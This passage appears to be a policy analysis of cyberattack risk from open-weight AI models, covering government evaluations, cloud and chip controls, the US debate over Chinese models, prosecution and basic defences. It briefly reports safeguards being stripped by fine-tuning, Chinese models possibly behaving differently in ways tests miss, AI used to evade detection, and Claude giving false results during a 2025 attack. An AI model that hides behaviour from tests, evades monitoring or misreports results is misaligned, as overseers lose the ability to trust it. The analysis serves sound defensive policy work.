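| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November | AISI | 8 December | 34 days |

The Kimi K3 results came early because Moonshot offered the model as a hosted service before publishing the weights. They were also less thorough, as UK AISI and CAISI estimated K3's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, which made the estimate less certain than those for other models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) took about three weeks and also covered the model's general ability and its safeguards. The Japanese institute took the longest with GLM-5.3 and found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超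 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

A warning three weeks after an open model's release is late for an operator who needs two months to install a patch. The operator also can't learn from a test score which flaws an attacker will use. Tests of closed models give much earlier notice, because open models have been matching them after several months. AISI used its July results this way, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes its conclusion that defenders had "a short window to prepare". Tests of the open model then show whether that window has closed.

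The American part of this service may be less dependable than the British part, since CAISI has reportedly stopped publishing its research.

### Customer checks by cloud and hosting companies

An attacker who cannot afford the hardware to run one of the largest open models has to rent it from a cloud company. The company could then ask who the customer is, but the June order does not require it to.

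A company that runs the model and sells the answers can read every request, so it can screen for attacks much as the developer of a closed model does. A company that only rents out machines sees who pays and how much computing they use, but usually not what they ask the model. An attacker who wants to keep requests private can therefore rent machines and load the model's weights onto them.

Checks on unusually large customers would also miss most attacks, because runs with a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro cost so little that an attacker's spending would look like that of any small business. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, even the distillation campaigns, which involved much heavier use, avoided attention by going through resellers and several providers.

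Rules in one country would leave plenty of alternatives. In a count Gomes cites, the United States and China together had 49 cloud regions (groups of data centres) offering the processors AI models need, and the rest of the world had 52. American companies probably run many of the foreign regions, so US rules could cover some of them. In November the Commerce Department also moved to restrict chip sales to third-party data centres abroad (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

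Smaller models do not need cloud computing. Gomes points to free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, which run compressed models on ordinary computers. These models are weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro but can still help with parts of an attack.

If the websites that distribute model weights checked users' identities or removed models, they would mostly inconvenience casual users. Hugging Face alone hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and a user can upload a copy of a removed model under a new name. Cloud companies can do more once an attack begins, because they can shut down the machines involved and preserve records for investigators.

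### Controls built into chips

Gomes argues that governments should control the hardware because people can copy and modify weights anywhere. Export rules failed to contain encryption software in the 1990s for the same reason. Unlike software, chips can't be copied by downloading them.

Gomes proposes attestation, in which a chip produces a signed record of what it has run so that an outsider can check it. Chips could also limit the size of any job that lacks such a record, or stop working outside an approved country. "Trusted execution environments", sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read, could help protect a closed model's weights from theft. Gomes thinks these controls will probably require an international body with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's.

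A limit on job size would be more useful against unauthorised training than against hacking. Suppose a chip blocked any unapproved job above 10^23 operations, the figure the EU uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. By the earlier estimate, an attack run of 100 million tokens takes roughly 2 × 10^19 operations, so an attacker could fit 5,000 runs into one job and split any further work into separate jobs.

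Gomes himself cites AISI's finding that training on a few dozen examples can remove a model's safeguards in minutes, and concludes that regulators' computing thresholds miss the most dangerous modifications. A limit built into a chip would miss them too, unless it was low enough to interrupt a lot of ordinary work. A chip could instead inspect what the user was doing, but that would mean monitoring private computers, and defenders' work would look much like attackers'.

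These controls would also take years to have much effect. Older chips would keep working without them, as Gomes acknowledges, and China would have to add them to Huawei's chips. He presents hardware as one of four layers, alongside software, institutions and liability, and accepts that none is enough by itself. Hardware would probably be the slowest of the four to help against hacking.

### The debate over Chinese models

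Kimi K3's launch in July led US officials to consider limiting American companies' use of Chinese models. The options included regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and security warnings, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises an Axios report. Officials had also examined adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, which the article says would effectively block American access to their technology without a licence.

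Z.ai's experience casts doubt on that last claim. The company was already on the list when Hugging Face, an American company, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July intrusion. The list mainly restricts exports to a company, whereas a public download goes from the company to the user.

Washington has so far taken narrower steps. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that, as of mid-October, officials had not put any developer on the list over distillation or imposed a general ban. Their response included restrictions on government purchases. The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that a federal ban on DeepSeek may also influence which models software firms and cloud providers choose.

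Much of the American industry opposed wider limits. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and more than 20 other companies published a letter warning that "premature restrictions" on open-weight models could "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas", according to *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Su, 2026), a commentary in China's state-run Global Times. Nvidia would lose business if fewer people used these models, because many run them on its chips. In a separate appeal, nearly 200 start-ups said a ban on Chinese models would put hundreds of start-ups out of business and hand the market to Anthropic, according to *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026).

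OpenAI has argued on both sides of the debate over open-weight models. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework, but OpenAI had not explained how the framework would work. OpenAI then signed the letter. In August its president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

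Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign the letter. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposes a ban. In a post published by Anthropic, he argued that banning American businesses from using open models would do nothing about cyberattacks, because attackers "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He wants tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He refused to sign partly because the letter claimed that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks developers should test that claim rather than assume it.

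Amodei's objection to a ban is persuasive, and he made it even though a ban might have brought his company customers. But his alternative, mandatory testing, has a similar weakness. An American requirement would not stop a Chinese company from publishing model weights at home, and Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work.

### Who would lose access

A US ban on Chinese AI models is unlikely to stop criminals from using them. The attackers who breached South Korean financial institutions with a DeepSeek model could have kept using it regardless of US rules for American companies. A ban might make hosted Chinese models harder to find on American services, and lost sales might slow their developers slightly, but nobody has measured either effect.

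The harm to lawful users is easier to see. Hugging Face's investigators would have lost the model they turned to when commercial models refused their requests. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics have warned that scrutiny of open models could protect the largest companies from competition.

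The case for limits is stronger where the danger is the model itself. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies already use Chinese models widely, and that these models may behave differently in ways ordinary tests do not detect. A power company might reasonably refuse to connect such a model to its controls. But even a narrow rule would be hard to enforce, because a supplier can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product. The committee compares this with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. Requiring suppliers to disclose which model a product contains would help customers avoid a suspect one, but it would not affect criminals who use the same weights.

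### Criminal enforcement under section 4

The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers. Section 4 lists existing laws against identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. It also covers people who use AI agents to obtain data illegally and then use it for a crime. The section creates no new offence or penalty, and it concerns the person who misuses a model rather than the developer who published it.

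Prosecution is one of the few measures aimed directly at attackers who use downloaded model weights. Prosecutors do not have to show which model the attacker used or whether its developer acted responsibly, but they do have to find the attacker. Downloaded weights make that harder because no developer has a record of the requests. Investigators have to rely on evidence from rented servers, payments, stolen data offered for sale, and victims' records.

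Criminal law is therefore most likely to deter people who live in countries that cooperate with American police and who have something to lose. It offers little protection against a state's own hackers, because their government will not hand them over. A prosecution may also take years, while an automated attacker can try to break into dozens of companies in a day. Section 4 does not give prosecutors extra staff, so they may bring fewer cases of other kinds because of the new priority.

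### Which basic defences still work

A security baseline is a minimum set of precautions, such as installing updates promptly, replacing default passwords and keeping unnecessary services off the internet. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June that models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away, urged organisations to prepare and called for a "whole-of-society response" (Fadilpašić, *'Act now'*, 2026). Britain's NCSC had told defenders in March to get ready for frontier AI.

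Governments can impose such precautions on themselves. The June order gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives for civilian federal systems, with separate instructions for military and national security systems. Private companies mostly receive advice, unless a regulator or a contract requires more.

Woodward and Rogoyski report that AI-run campaigns had so far used familiar weaknesses: unpatched systems, default credentials and exposed services. They conclude that AI "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound". These campaigns are good evidence of how attackers got in, but weaker evidence that sound cyber-hygiene stopped them elsewhere, because failed attacks rarely become public. The group that used Claude in 2025 failed against most of its targets, perhaps because of good security, Claude's false results, or both.

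AISI's cyber ranges test defences more directly. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten runs on "Doing Life", a small company network, which shows that basic security guidance does not reliably stop a model that is already inside. The model did worse when it had to break in from outside, and it never solved "Zero Energy", which has stronger controls. Closing the obvious ways in and adding stronger controls still seems to stop the best open model tested, but not GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra.

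The ranges also leave out an important defence, a person who notices the attack. The NCSC found in March that AI attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Suppose each attempt on a company has a chance *s* of succeeding and a chance *d* of alerting someone who then shuts the attacker out. If the attacker keeps trying and these chances stay the same, the probability of eventual success is *s*/(*s* + *d*).

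| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of detection per attempt | Chance the attacker eventually succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 5% | 67% |
| 10% | 20% | 33% |
| 2% | 5% | 29% |
| 2% | 20% | 9% |

Without detection, cheap repeated attempts eventually defeat even a fairly strong defence. Detection makes each failed attempt a risk for the attacker. The real chances will vary, and an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts. Attempts may also become less noticeable as attackers use AI to avoid detection, which the operator linked to Midnight Blizzard has already done.

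Detection needs people as well as software, and small organisations have few to spare. Under the June order, officials are to look for grant money for applicants developing AI tools that find vulnerabilities. The order does not mention grants to help a town's water utility install the resulting patches or pay someone to answer an alarm at night.
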